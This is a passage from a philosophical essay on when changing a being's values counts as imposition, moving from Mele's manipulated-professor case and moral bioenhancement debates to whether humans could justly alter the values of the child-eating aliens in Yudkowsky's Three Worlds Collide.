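*Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, by Cyr, retells Alfred Mele's best-known example, which is about two philosophy professors. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought about carefully over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and then brainwashers who give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase everything that competes with it. Beth now happily stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript.

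Beth endorses her new values as fully as Ann endorses hers, so Frankfurt's account can't tell them apart. Mele thinks their histories do. He holds that someone does not act freely, and is not morally responsible for an act, if four things are true:

1. For years, their values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. They were responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which they did not consent and for which they are not responsible, suddenly and radically changed their values and made the act attractive.
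4. They now either cannot bring themselves to do anything else, or could do so only because of other values that the manipulators gave them.

The conditions fit a more extreme case even better, in which a woman who worked hard to become exceptionally kind wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer.

Cyr objects that everyone starts with values they had no control over. He argues that if a child can be slightly responsible for the first act that flows from such values, so can Beth, whose new values are equally a matter of luck. Mele replies that even small children have shaped their values a little by learning from what happened when they acted on them. If manipulators gave a nice little boy the values of a rascal overnight, it would seem unfair to blame him for being unkind the next morning, even if he had never been responsible for being nice. Cyr thinks Beth is responsible for reviewing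 the manuscript, but much less so than Ann would be, and that Beth's responsibility grows as she reflects on her new values. McKenna's *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (2012) also defends Frankfurt's side. Manuel Vargas goes further than Cyr and thinks that if Beth had evil values for a single day, she would be responsible for the evil she did that day.

Vargas could be right about whether we may blame Beth, and the dean would still have imposed the values on her. Before the operation, Beth had settled views about how to live and could have refused. The dean replaced those views without asking her. Evolution and upbringing did nothing like this to her, because she had no earlier values to replace when they supplied her first ones.

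A stroke could have taken the same values from Beth, and so could a sudden religious conversion, which Cyr thinks reduces responsibility in much the same way as manipulation. Her loss might be as great in either case, but nobody would have imposed anything on her. The dean caused that loss and also subjected her to his own purposes, which he would have done even if he had sincerely believed she would be better off.

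### Wanting only what one can get

People can also shape one another's values without intervening directly in the brain, by controlling which options are available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, and called this an adaptive preference. The fox's taste changes without his awareness, unlike that of someone who deliberately learns to be content with what is possible.

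Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described women in a desert area of southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but apparently saw nothing wrong with this. After a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they began to demand clean water and electricity. Unlike the fox, they had not given up an earlier wish, because they had never expected anything better. Nussbaum also noted that adapting can be harmless, as when a child stops wanting to fly like a bird. She separated the harmful cases from the harmless ones using a list of what every human being should be able to do and be, which includes being healthy.

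Neither Frankfurt's account nor Mele's four conditions would classify the women's earlier contentment as imposed. They might have endorsed it at every level of reflection, and no manipulator had suddenly changed them. Nussbaum's list would classify it as imposed, but she wrote the list for humans, so we can't use it to determine what a hive worker needs.

Elster's fox suggests a test that is easier to apply to other species. We could give the workers a real alternative and see whether they still want what they wanted before. If colonies have always killed workers who refused to die on demand, some of the workers' devotion may disappear once refusing is safe. If it survives, that is some evidence that the workers hadn't merely adjusted their wants to their lack of options. The test is imperfect because living with a new option can create new tastes as well as reveal old ones. Workers who spent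 ten years in comfort might come to value it even if they hadn't wanted it before.

### From argument to rewiring

People don't call a value imposed merely because someone else influenced it. Some ways of changing a being's mind leave more to its own judgement than others.

| Influence | How it works | What is left to the subject's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Offers facts and arguments | The subject can reject them |
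| Education | Forms the ability to judge while also filling it with content | Little at first, and more if pupils may question what they learn |
| Incentives | Change what an action costs or brings | The subject decides how to act, though habit may later change what it values |
| Covert manipulation | Uses hidden cues, false beliefs or fears the subject hasn't noticed | The subject judges, but on material that somebody has rigged |
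| Direct rewiring | Changes the values themselves | Nothing during the change, though the subject may be able to judge the result |

Incentives are hard to classify as imposing a value or leaving it to choice, because they can work across generations. The first Mormons to give up polygamy did so under pressure, but their descendants came to disapprove of polygamy. When the incentive is a threat, there is also the question of whether a bargain made under it binds anyone.

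Education covers an even wider range. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, recommends bringing children up to put themselves in other people's shoes. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the state shows babies of a servile caste flowers and then gives them electric shocks so that they will grow up hating nature. It does this because a love of nature would create no work for factories. Neither group of children consents. But children raised as Harris recommends learn a way of thinking that they can later use to criticise their teachers. The children in Huxley's novel acquire, without any argument, an aversion that serves the state.

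Manipulation can be slight. In another of Mele's cases, Carl has resolved not to eat snacks but gives in to the urge about one day in ten. A prankster flashes a subliminal message that causes an urge of the usual strength, and Carl gives in. Mele thinks he is probably still responsible, since he could have resisted as he normally does. Cyr points out that we could make the message gradually stronger until Carl was as helpless as Beth, and that it would be strange if his responsibility vanished at one particular step. The same reasoning suggests that imposition doesn't begin at one particular step either.

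Rewiring a person's motives might also leave much to that person's judgement. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend using drugs or other biomedical means to strengthen people's moral motives. Harris objects that such methods bypass reasoning. Racial prejudice, he argues, usually rests on false beliefs, and the obvious remedy is education. Persson and Savulescu reply that they want people to feel more sympathy *in response to reasons for it*, which requires people to recognise those reasons.

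This reply works well for humans who already think they should care more about the distant poor but can't bring themselves to. A drug would help them live up to their own judgement. The reply works less well for the pebble sorters, who have made no such judgement. Giving them sympathy would replace their question rather than help them answer it.

### Altering a being and creating one

Someone who wanted a species with different values might create new beings instead of altering existing ones. Mele's four conditions would then not apply, because they concern people whose earlier values someone has overturned. He deliberately does not require a responsible agent to have a past. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence with an adult's beliefs and values and the ability to shed any value she wants to. If such a being is possible, he thinks she could hold her values autonomously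 from her first moment.

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that creators can violate the autonomy of beings they design to serve willingly. He considers future AI systems that matter morally, are about as sophisticated as humans, and have been designed to want only to serve. They enjoy serving, do nothing immoral, are free to leave, and have never had any other desires. Bales gives two main reasons why their autonomy is still impaired. First, all their desires derive from human desires. For example, they want to vacuum only because some human wants a clean room. Second, their makers gave them these desires for the makers' own benefit, which treats the servants' agency as a tool.

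Bales doubts that his own autonomy would be impaired if a god had created him. He suspects that it is permissible for creators to choose a being's goals if they have its flourishing in mind and leave it plenty of freedom to decide how to flourish.

The servants enjoy their lives and would otherwise not exist, so one could object that they have nothing to complain about. Bales answers with Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life. But the example supports him less than it seems to, because a human slave, unlike the willing servant, will want to be free. His argument from derivative desires also applies to a hive worker who wants only what her colony wants, since her desires are as derivative as any servant's, though no one designed her. Bales could accept that she lacks autonomy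 too. If that seems too harsh, his other reason, about the makers' purposes, is better because it applies to the servant but not to the worker.

So makers who design such a servant may wrong it, but in a different way from the dean. They do not overrule its judgement, because it has none until they have finished.

A powerful neighbour could exploit this difference. Suppose it left every living pebble sorter alone but altered all their eggs, so that the next generation cared about welfare and found pebbles dull. No individual would lose a value it had held. But the neighbour would still have overridden the parents, who would have refused the change if asked and would now watch their children scatter the heaps.

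### Approval afterwards

On the morning after the operation, Beth would probably thank the dean if she learned what he had done. But her thanks would be very little evidence that the change was good, because she would also have thanked him if the brainwashers had made her care about nothing but stamps.

A lack of complaints doesn't show that a change was acceptable either. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, imagines a powerful machine that decides sight leads people into temptation and makes all future children blind. The children would not know what they were missing. He also thinks he would plainly have been wronged if the machine had erased his Italian while he slept, even if he had died without ever needing it again.

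A person's approval of her new values means more when it rests on values that the change left alone. A year later in Mele's story, Beth has found that hard philosophical work supports what she always valued most, and she embraces her new values for that reason. The dean did not give her those older values. If Beth has really judged the new values by them, and could have given up the new ones if they had failed, the new values are now fairly described as hers, though it doesn't follow that the dean was entitled to do what he did.

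The same argument applies to refusal before a change. The pebble sorters would refuse to stop loving primes because they love primes, so their refusal is no better than later approval as evidence about whether the change would be good. Anyone who dismisses approval after a change for this reason has to explain why refusal before it should count.

Refusal withholds permission as well as supplying evidence. A patient may refuse an operation even when the surgeon is right about its benefits, because it is the patient's body. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch similarly uses the value of autonomy to explain why consent matters, but warns that no explanation of something so basic can go very deep. The pebble sorters' refusal matters because they are the ones living by the values in question. Their altered successors' approval cannot give permission for the change because it comes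 after the change has been made.

### Consent beforehand

If the pebble sorters asked for the change, nobody would be overriding them, provided they knew roughly what it would do, could refuse without being punished, and weren't acting on a lie. Even then, some philosophers doubt that anyone can choose new values rationally. Marcela Herdova, whose argument Cyr discusses, draws on L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, which change what a person cares about. She concludes that people can't choose a major change in their values for the reasons that might justify it. A pebble sorter isn't yet moved by others' suffering, so that suffering can't be its reason for choosing to care.

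It could agree for reasons it already has, though. It might expect that pebble sorters with some sympathy would fight fewer wars and lose fewer heaps. That might turn out to be a poor reason, but people often make binding choices for poor reasons, and we don't say that someone else imposed the results on them.

People can also come to reject what they once consented to. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that age will make him selfish, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he begs her. Years later he begs her to revoke it. A species that agreed to a gradual change could likewise want to withdraw its consent halfway through. If it can still stop the process, those carrying it out should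 presumably listen. When nobody can stop or reverse a change, much more depends on the initial consent, so we should hold it to a higher standard.

Consent is harder to establish for a whole species than for one person. When the Super Happy People, another species in Yudkowsky's story, offer to change humanity, it is unclear whose agreement would count. If 99 per cent of a species of ten billion voted to accept such an offer, 100 million would have refused. Majorities do impose laws on minorities, and the usual justification is that the losers may win next time, since they can go on thinking a law is bad and campaign to repeal it. That justification fails when the majority changes the losers' values, because the losers would then no longer disagree. The majority could change only its own members, though that may not be possible if the change spreads by infection or if the two groups can no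 longer live together.

The unborn can't vote on a change of values, but they can't consent to inheriting their parents' present values either. If their lack of consent ruled out every change, it would also rule out leaving things as they are. Parents have to decide for them, but can leave them able to decide differently later. Children who grow up with a new value and the ability to question it are better placed than children whose parents have made it permanent.

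In the hive species, it isn't even clear who should be asked for consent. If the colony makes decisions and the workers only carry them out, the colony may be the only one able to give considered consent. But a human negotiator who accepted it would be letting colonies agree to changes in the minds of workers who have feelings of their own.

### The God Machine

In 2012, Savulescu and Persson devised a thought experiment that separates several of these issues. The God Machine is a computer that monitors every human mind and can alter it within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to decide to commit a grave crime such as murder, torture or rape, and makes that person change their mind or forget the idea. It ignores petty theft and tax evasion, because its inventors think that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only to prevent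 a greater evil.

Harris's objection comes from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks goodness has to be a choice, and that there is "no virtue in doing what you must". Persson and Savulescu answer that most people would never trigger the machine, and that these people would refrain from murder for the same reasons as now and deserve the same credit. They argue that someone who decides to stay in a room without knowing the door is locked still stays freely, though he could not have left.

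Harris replies that such a person has still lost something. If officials secretly cancelled your passport, you would be less free even if you never tried to travel. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, suggests this is because Harris thinks our choices must make a difference to what happens, as well as being free. Under the God Machine, nobody would be murdered whatever anyone chose.

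That is a real loss, and the passport shows it better than Milton does. But Harris also has to show that the loss is worse than the murders, and his case for that is weak, as Pugh notes. Savulescu and Persson wrote in their original paper, which *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes, that the absence of victims would outweigh the loss. Few people would tell a murdered child's parents that the killer's freedom had been worth it. Savulescu and Persson add that the law already denies us the freedom to murder, but concede that the machine goes further by removing the ability.

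It is less clear whether the God Machine imposes *values*. Pugh distinguishes freedom of action from freedom of choice. In *A Clockwork Orange*, Alex undergoes a treatment that makes him sick whenever he starts to form a violent intention. He can't carry it out, but he may want to as much as ever. A treatment that changed his feelings, so that he never decided on violence, would affect his choices. The God Machine also affects choices, but only one at a time. Persson and Savulescu themselves do not call this moral enhancement, because it does not improve people's motives.

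The accounts of ownership disagree about the machine. On Frankfurt's account, if a man hates his murderous rages, the machine stops a desire that was never fully his, and he might be grateful. If a contented murderer wholly endorses his plan, the machine gives him a decision that is not his own. Mele's conditions apply to neither man, because changing your mind about a single act doesn't radically transform your values. But neither man consented, and neither changed his mind for a reason he could have weighed.

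It may also be hard to remove an intention and nothing else. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* questions whether the machine is intelligible, given how beliefs, desires and intentions are connected. Suppose a man hates his rival, has a gun and expects to get away with it. If he suddenly finds that he doesn't intend to shoot, he will wonder why. To keep him from noticing, the machine may have to reduce the hatred too, and after a few hundred adjustments like this it would have given him a different character.

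The inventors say that the machine restricts freedom only slightly. This is true for humans, because few of them ever decide to kill. Among the Babyeaters, it would have to stop nearly every parent, every year, from doing what they most admire. A machine that is a minor safeguard for humans could therefore completely take over the Babyeaters' moral life.

Harris also asked who would review the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest a democratically elected assembly, which could move borderline acts on or off the forbidden list. Killing or torturing innocent people who have not consented would stay on the list permanently, and if the assembly's members were about to decide to remove those acts, the machine would change their minds. People could therefore consent to the machine's control over those acts but never withdraw that consent.

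### When a value counts as imposed

These cases suggest three conditions. Another agent has imposed a value on a being if:

1. the agent produced the value, or cleared away the values that stood against it, deliberately or knowing that this would happen;
2. the change bypassed the being's judgement or went ahead against its refusal; and
3. the being had not agreed to the change beforehand, freely and with a fair idea of what it would do.

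The pebble sorters' love of primes fails the first condition, a value learned from a good argument fails the second, and one that a volunteer asked for fails the third. Beth's new values meet all three. An imposed value can later become the being's own if the being examines it by standards that the change didn't affect and is able to give it up. The value was still imposed, but that doesn't settle whether imposing it was wrong. Most people accept, for example, that a parent may train a toddler to fear traffic without consulting the toddler's judgement.

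Toddlers are also an unclear case, because they have so little judgement to bypass. How much their teachers impose probably depends on whether the children can question the lesson when they are older. Incentives that change a people's values over several generations are unclear too, because each generation makes its own decisions under conditions that others have arranged. Where influence is a matter of degree, as with Carl's snacks, the second condition is also a matter of degree.

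Beings created with selected values fit the conditions for imposition worst. They had no judgement to bypass and could not have refused, so strictly speaking nobody imposed the values on them, even if their makers treated them as tools. The altered eggs of the pebble sorters are a harder case. Nobody imposed a love of welfare on the children, but their parents had a judgement and would have refused the change, which makes them the last of their kind to care about heaps.

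## Changing another species' values to stop a harm

The pebble sorters' neighbour would have little excuse for altering their eggs, because sorting pebbles needn't hurt anyone. The case for altering a species is much stronger if its values lead it to torture and kill, as the Babyeaters' values do. Humans meet the Babyeaters in *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella that Yudkowsky published online in 2009 to illustrate some points about metaethics. They also meet the Super Happy People, who are far more advanced than humans and find human life intolerable as well as the Babyeaters'.

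### How eating children became a duty

In the opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human crew works out how the Babyeaters' morality evolved. Their ancestors spawned hundreds of young at a time, as many fish do. They took up farming when they were about as clever as chimpanzees, formed tribes to guard their crops, and kept the tribe's young in shared pens. The crops could not feed all the young, but each parent gained by adding more to the pen, because more of its own were then likely to survive. The tribe, however, raised more offspring in total if it killed most of the young and looked after the rest well. A parent who spared its own young would have had an advantage over other parents, so tribes treated anyone who hid a child or showed one mercy as a traitor.

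Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can stabilise almost any rule in this way. The Babyeaters evolved emotions that supported the killing. Their sense of honour, friendship and loyalty later grew out of those emotions, and their symbol for "wrong" also means mercy.

The Babyeaters no longer need to kill their children. They could use technology to avoid having more than they can raise, but they choose not to. They love their children, and they admire parents who have the strength to overcome that love.

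The victims in the story are sentient children, though some summaries wrongly describe them as infants who are not yet sentient. They have full-sized brains, they talk and play, and they protest as their parents eat them. The crew thinks "preteens" would be a better word than "babies". A child's brain resists digestion, so the child probably goes on suffering for about a month after its parent swallows it. The Babyeaters eat about ten children per adult each year. If each child takes a month to die, then about five children are dying at any moment for every six adults.

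Neither species can persuade the other. The Babyeaters send the humans a long, careful argument for eating their own children, based on what they take to be universal principles. For example, they argue that killing most of one's young speeds up evolution and so helps a species survive. The humans notice that the Babyeaters could speed up evolution even more by spawning thousands of young instead of hundreds, but have never tried. The Babyeaters had also been eating their children for millions of years before they knew what evolution was.

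### The Super Happy People's terms

The Super Happy People store their thoughts and their genes in the same medium, and share both when they have sex. They feel what others feel, and long ago they rid themselves of bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict. Learning about the Babyeaters incapacitates nearly all of their crew, and human suffering distresses them too. When the human commander, Akon, says that humans have chosen to live with pain, their spokeswoman replies that human children have made no such choice, and that a child in pain only calls for it to stop, without thinking about what it means.

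She then proposes that all three species change.

| Species | What it would have to change | What it would get |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Their young would become self-aware only after the hunt, though they could still flee, scream and make simple objections. Babyeaters would also lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | The other two species would start eating their young as well |
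| Humans | They would lose bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles, have extra infants, and eat most of them just before they became sentient | A form of love that the Super Happy People think would enhance their own, and neighbours who make art and jokes |
| Super Happy People | They would have extra infants and eat most of them too. They would also come to want more complex pleasures, make art that humans enjoy, and acquire a sense of humour, though they still would not lie | An end to suffering that they would otherwise share, with no significant loss of pleasure |

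The Super Happy People expect the Babyeaters to refuse and intend to force them. They hope humans will be more reasonable, but humans could not resist them either. Akon admits that the Super Happy People are offering more than his own crew was going to offer the Babyeaters. The crew's best plan included no compensation. They would have sterilised the adults, imprisoned or killed those who resisted, and altered the children's minds so that they would not grow up wanting to eat their own young.

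### Two endings

The crew then discovers that a ship like theirs can make a star explode, which would close every route through its system. If they destroyed the star where the three ships met, the Super Happy People could not reach humanity, but nobody could reach the Babyeater children either. Akon accepts the terms.

Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In "Last Tears", humans keep the bargain. A quarter of the ship's crew kill themselves when they learn of it, and on Earth many parents kill their children and themselves before the Super Happy People arrive. Akon waits, cries for the last time, and lives happily ever after. In "Sacrificial Fire", the officer responsible for the crew's sanity knocks Akon out before he can keep his word. The ship flies back to Huygens, a human colony on the way to Earth, gives its people less than four hours' warning, and blows up its sun. This kills fifteen billion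 people but keeps the rest of humanity safe, and the Super Happy People can still save the Babyeater children.

Yudkowsky called "Sacrificial Fire" the true ending, though he had told readers it would count as that only if one of them thought of it in time. Many readers disagreed, and All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* lists preferring "Last Tears" among the most common reactions to the story. One explanation it offers is that people who reject a life of pure pleasure usually imagine something like a rat that presses a lever until it dies, whereas the Super Happy People have friends, explore space and make discoveries. The choice is then between a dissatisfied Socrates and a satisfied Archimedes, rather than Mill's satisfied pig.

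In *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?*, a reply to critics, Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hard to present the Super Happy People's case as well as he could, because a story's villain should look reasonable. He may have made the case more persuasive than he intended. One reader said the story had pushed them further towards the Super Happy side. Another asked why escaping the change was worth 15 billion lives at Huygens but not worth destroying Earth, and found no argument in the story for that distinction.

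The commenter HughRistik defended the refusal on practical grounds, arguing that the Super Happy People could not remove pain from a human brain and leave everything else unchanged. Without shame and guilt, for example, people would behave worse, so the Super Happy People would have to remove aggression too. Each change would require another, until the changed humans were much more like the Super Happy People than like us. This is a good reason to distrust such an offer in real life, but HughRistik admitted that the story shows none of it. As Yudkowsky tells it, the changed humans would still have art, stories and love, and it is hard to see how preventing the change could be worth 15 billion lives unless keeping human values matters enormously for its own sake.

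The economist Robin Hanson objected more generally that a good writer can change readers' moral beliefs just by choosing which dilemmas to present and in what order, so he preferred explicit arguments.

### The argument for altering the Babyeaters

An explicit argument might go like this:

1. Babyeater children are moral patients, meaning that their interests count morally in their own right.
2. They do not consent to what their parents do to them.
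3. Outsiders may interfere with someone to prevent serious harm to others.
4. Altering the Babyeaters' values is the least harmful means that would work.
5. So outsiders may alter the Babyeaters' values.

Humans might not know enough to assert the first premise. When the science fiction writer Peter Watts recommended the story in a blog post, *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, one of his readers did not believe that a crew could learn so much about alien minds from a hastily translated archive. Perhaps pain means something else to creatures made of crystal, or their religion promises heaven to anyone whose parents eat them. In a real encounter, this would be a strong reason to check before acting. But another reader, DB Ellis, pointed out that the Babyeaters' own writings resolve this doubt. Parents feel intense sympathy for the children they eat, which is why they call the practice a sacrifice.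 Both species agree that the children suffer, but they disagree about whether this is a reason to stop.

The second premise is also hard to deny, since the children run away. About 99 in 100 don't survive, and the survivors approve of the practice only once they have developed adult emotions, so their approval is no better as evidence than Beth's thanks to her dean. A better defence of the practice is that during a famine, a child who didn't know whether it would survive might have agreed to the killing, because more children would reach adulthood that way. That defence stopped working once the Babyeaters could have fewer children.

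Most people accept the third premise within their own society. One of the human officers asks whether it would be right for Babyeaters to eat human children, and if not, what difference the children's species makes. Nobody in the story has a good answer. Another officer protests that the Babyeaters are not evil. That may be true, but one can stop somebody from killing a child without blaming or punishing them. Intervention is permissible only if it has a reasonable chance of success and the harm it does is in proportion to the harm it prevents. An invasion that wiped out the Babyeaters, children included, would fail that test.

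### Milder ways to protect the children

The fourth premise is the weakest, because the humans have several other options. They could leave the Babyeaters alone, which would respect the adults' judgement, but ten children would still die each year for each adult.

The humans could also keep trying to persuade the Babyeaters. The crew's expert on aliens fears that if the Babyeaters became convinced they had done something so terrible, they would hunt one another down until none were left, because they have no concept of forgiveness. She may be too pessimistic, since she also reports that they stopped fighting wars once they accepted that a large group can make a reasonable mistake and that its members need not die for it. A reformer could also appeal to the love they already have for their children. But persuasion might take generations, and children would keep dying in the meantime, so it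 could only supplement some kind of protection.

Humans could restrain the adults without altering their minds, but they would also have to limit births, or the population would multiply many times over in a generation. The expert thinks that Babyeaters who could not eat their young would loathe themselves, and that it would be kinder to kill them. Their misery would be a serious harm, but surely less bad than what the children suffer, and nobody has asked the adults whether they would prefer to die. A greater difficulty is that someone would have to police every family forever.

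Rescuing the children would save those alive now, but they would grow up, develop adult emotions and want to eat children of their own. Unless something else changed, the rescuers would eventually have to imprison them.

This leads to the crew's plan to alter only the next generation. A change made before a child's adult emotions developed would remove no value the child already held. The parents would object, as the pebble sorters would have objected to a change in their eggs. But parents' authority over a child's upbringing depends on their looking after the child, and these parents are demanding to be allowed to kill it. Rescuers could also ask a child who had escaped the hunt whether it wanted to grow up to hunt others. The child could not know what being an adult is like, but it would understand the victim's side better than any adult does.

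The Super Happy People would mainly alter the victims, so that adults could go on hunting young who flee and scream but are not aware of anything. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay on how people with opposed values could cooperate, similarly proposes lifelike robot animals whose capacity to suffer switches off when a predator eats them. Some deep ecologists, who value wild nature for its own sake, might accept this, and people who care about animal welfare could too.

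The Babyeaters seem to value giving up a child they love, who has a mind and wants to live, rather than the act of eating. They would probably regard a hunt for mindless prey as a sham, so for the proposal to satisfy them, the Super Happy People would have to change the adults' values as well.

If milder means fail, the argument supports altering the next generation. It gives much less support to altering the minds of living adults, because once they can no longer eat children, changing what they want prevents no further harm to the children. It might relieve the adults' misery, but that would be a reason to offer them the change rather than force it on them.

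### The same argument applied to humans

The Super Happy People could make the same argument about humans. Human children are moral patients who have not consented to pain, and their parents let them go on feeling it. Humans who would interfere with the Babyeaters therefore have to find a relevant difference between the two cases.

Humans could start with severity, since a month of dying is far worse than a broken finger. The Super Happy People seem to agree, because they plan to deal with the Babyeaters first. Watts warned that words like "mild" and "extreme" depend on what someone is used to. Two bowls of rice a day would delight a starving man but might make Bill Gates miserable. Ellis replied that severity depends on how bad the experience is for the one who has it, not on how much it upsets an observer. This seems right, and it helps the human case, because most children with a grazed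 knee are soon playing again. But some human children die slowly and in great pain, so although severity is a good reason for the Super Happy People to leave embarrassment alone, it doesn't justify ignoring childhood cancer.

Human adults can consent to suffering in a way that children cannot. An adult who puts up with heartbreak is not hurting anybody else, so changing that adult by force would be paternalism, which means interfering with someone against their will for their own good. Children could be helped without redesigning the species. The Super Happy People could supply better painkillers, or give children a way to switch pain off and let them decide as adults whether to keep that ability. If some parents refused, overriding them would be no stranger than what courts in many countries already do when parents refuse life-saving treatment for a child.

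Some readers looked for a method between arguing with a species and rewiring it. Ellis suggested making the Babyeaters experience their children's agony. A reader of *Three Worlds Decide (5/8)*, the chapter in which the Super Happy People make their offer, thought that humans too would see the Super Happy point of view more easily if they could feel their own children's pain. Sharing an experience gives people information they may lack. It might not change the Babyeaters, though. They already sympathise with their victims and are proud of acting against that sympathy, so stronger sympathy could make the sacrifice seem nobler to them.

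Humans might also say that pain is valuable because it warns us of injury. People born unable to feel it often hurt themselves badly without noticing. But engineers as good as the Super Happy People could make a warning that works without being unpleasant. Akon argues that the Super Happy People must also think pain is sometimes better than pleasure, since they suffer when others suffer and would presumably think less of themselves if they didn't. Their spokeswoman answers that they never chose suffering with others as an ideal, and that if they met a species they could not repair, they would stop sharing its pain and keep only the urge to relieve it.

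The Babyeaters' argument from evolution should make humans suspicious of their own defence of pain. In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test for checking such defences. If people think it would be bad to have less of something, we should ask whether it would be good to have more. If they reject both, they need to explain why the present amount is best. The Babyeaters fail the test when the humans wonder why they don't spawn thousands. Humans seem to fail it over physical pain, since hardly any parents wish their children had more toothache. They may do better with grief, because someone who thinks grief is part of love might well want to grieve more for a friend they had neglected.

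Finally, humans could object that without pain and sorrow they would no longer be human. The Babyeaters could make the same objection, and they would lose even more of themselves, because all their virtues grew out of eating children. So if such a loss rules out changing humans, it also rules out changing the Babyeaters.

Yudkowsky also made his future humans' values a little alien to us. They have legalised non-consensual sex, and the few people still alive from our time were so horrified that they nearly overthrew the government. Readers who share their horror are judging another society's values much as the Super Happy People judge ours. They could use the argument from harm to demand protection for the victims.

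The two cases differ most usefully in how severe the harm is and whether milder means are available. These differences would let humans stop the Babyeaters by force and still refuse most of what the Super Happy People want. But by the same reasoning, humans would have to let the Super Happy People relieve children in severe pain, even against the parents' wishes. Preventing harm could never justify making humans eat non-sentient infants, because this protects nobody. It is a concession to the Babyeaters, and humans would need to agree to it.

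### Mill on forcing others to be civilised

John Stuart Mill discussed a real dispute of this kind in *On Liberty* (1859). A writer had called for a "civilizade" against the Mormons of Utah because they practised polygamy. Mill strongly disapproved of polygamy, which he thought chained women and freed men from their obligations to them. But he knew of no community with "a right to force another to be civilised". He argued that the Mormons had moved to a remote place, attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members leave. The women had married as voluntarily as women elsewhere did, and had not asked outsiders for help. He thought people who objected could send missionaries instead of using force.

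The Babyeaters fail nearly all of Mill's conditions. Their children did not join the practice voluntarily and cannot leave, and screaming is as clear a call for help as they can make. Mill's central principle, that a society may use force against its members only to prevent harm to others, would protect the children. Human adults who put up with embarrassment meet his conditions. Mill also held that the offence people take at someone's way of life counts for less than that person's own attachment to it. The Super Happy People's distress at human sorrow would therefore not, in his view, entitle them to intervene.

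His conditions are hard to apply. In 1870, thousands of Mormon women met in Salt Lake City to protest against a federal anti-polygamy bill. They may have been defending a life they had chosen, or one they had learned to want because they had no other. Outsiders could infer even less from a lack of protest among the Babyeaters, because Babyeaters execute heretics.

Mill also made a large exception for "barbarians". He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern them if it aimed to improve them and succeeded. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and in 1858 he drafted a defence of its rule in India that listed the suppression of widow-burning and female infanticide among its achievements. The ordinary principle about harm to others is enough to justify saving infants without this exception. The exception permits far more, and the Super Happy People could use it against us,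 since by their standards humans are backward because we could have repaired ourselves and didn't. Watts noted that when human groups have treated their own standards as the norm for everyone, it has rarely ended well.

British officials in India found that some Rajput families killed their daughters partly because weddings were ruinously expensive. Besides punishing the killings, the officials tried to limit what families spent on weddings. A reform like this changes the circumstances that support a practice and lets people's values adjust later. It would probably not work on the Babyeaters, who have kept their practice long after the scarcity that produced it ended.

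In another essay of 1859, Mill argued that a people given freedom from outside would seldom keep it, because they had not developed the qualities needed to defend it. This practical objection is a serious one for ordinary armies and missionaries, but the Super Happy People could avoid it by building those qualities into the people they changed. Only Mill's objection of principle would then apply to them.

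### Whether to end predation

Some philosophers have applied the argument from harm to animals on Earth. In "The Meat Eaters", a 2010 *New York Times* essay, Jeff McMahan argued that if suffering is bad for an animal when humans cause it, it is just as bad when a lion does, so we have a reason to prevent it. He imagined letting carnivorous species die out gradually and replacing them with plant-eaters, or altering their genes so that their descendants would no longer eat meat. He thought we should do this if we could do it without causing more harm than we prevented.

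The usual objection to ending predation is that we couldn't do it without causing other harm. Without predators, deer and other grazing animals might multiply until they stripped the land and starved, which may be a worse death than being killed by a wolf. McMahan accepts that with our present knowledge any large attempt would probably do more harm than good. His claim is conditional, but he thinks it can still matter in practice. For example, so few Siberian tigers are left that their extinction would hardly affect the region's ecology. Restoring them to their old numbers would lead to many more animals being killed, and McMahan thinks this counts against doing it.

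Other critics say he overlooks the value of wild animals' ways of life. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that wild animals form something like sovereign communities, which can run their own lives and which humans should not take over. On their view, predation is one of the conditions these communities live under and doesn't show that the communities have failed. They would still allow humans to rescue an individual animal or prevent a disaster.

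The philosopher Oscar Horta replied that most wild animals never get to live such a life. Many species produce thousands or millions of young, and nearly all of them die soon after birth, often painfully. If a human state lost almost all its citizens like this, we would say it had failed and needed help. How much this matters depends on whether such tiny animals can suffer, which is uncertain for many of them. If they can, painful early deaths like those that shaped the Babyeaters' morality are normal on Earth, though most parents here take no part in them and have no views about them.

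In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum suggested a way to protect prey while respecting what predators need. She described a zoo that gave its tiger a large ball on a rope to imitate the weight and resistance of a gazelle. The tiger could use its strength and skill without killing anything. The ball might satisfy a tiger better than mindless prey would satisfy a Babyeater, because a tiger presumably doesn't care whether its victim has a mind.

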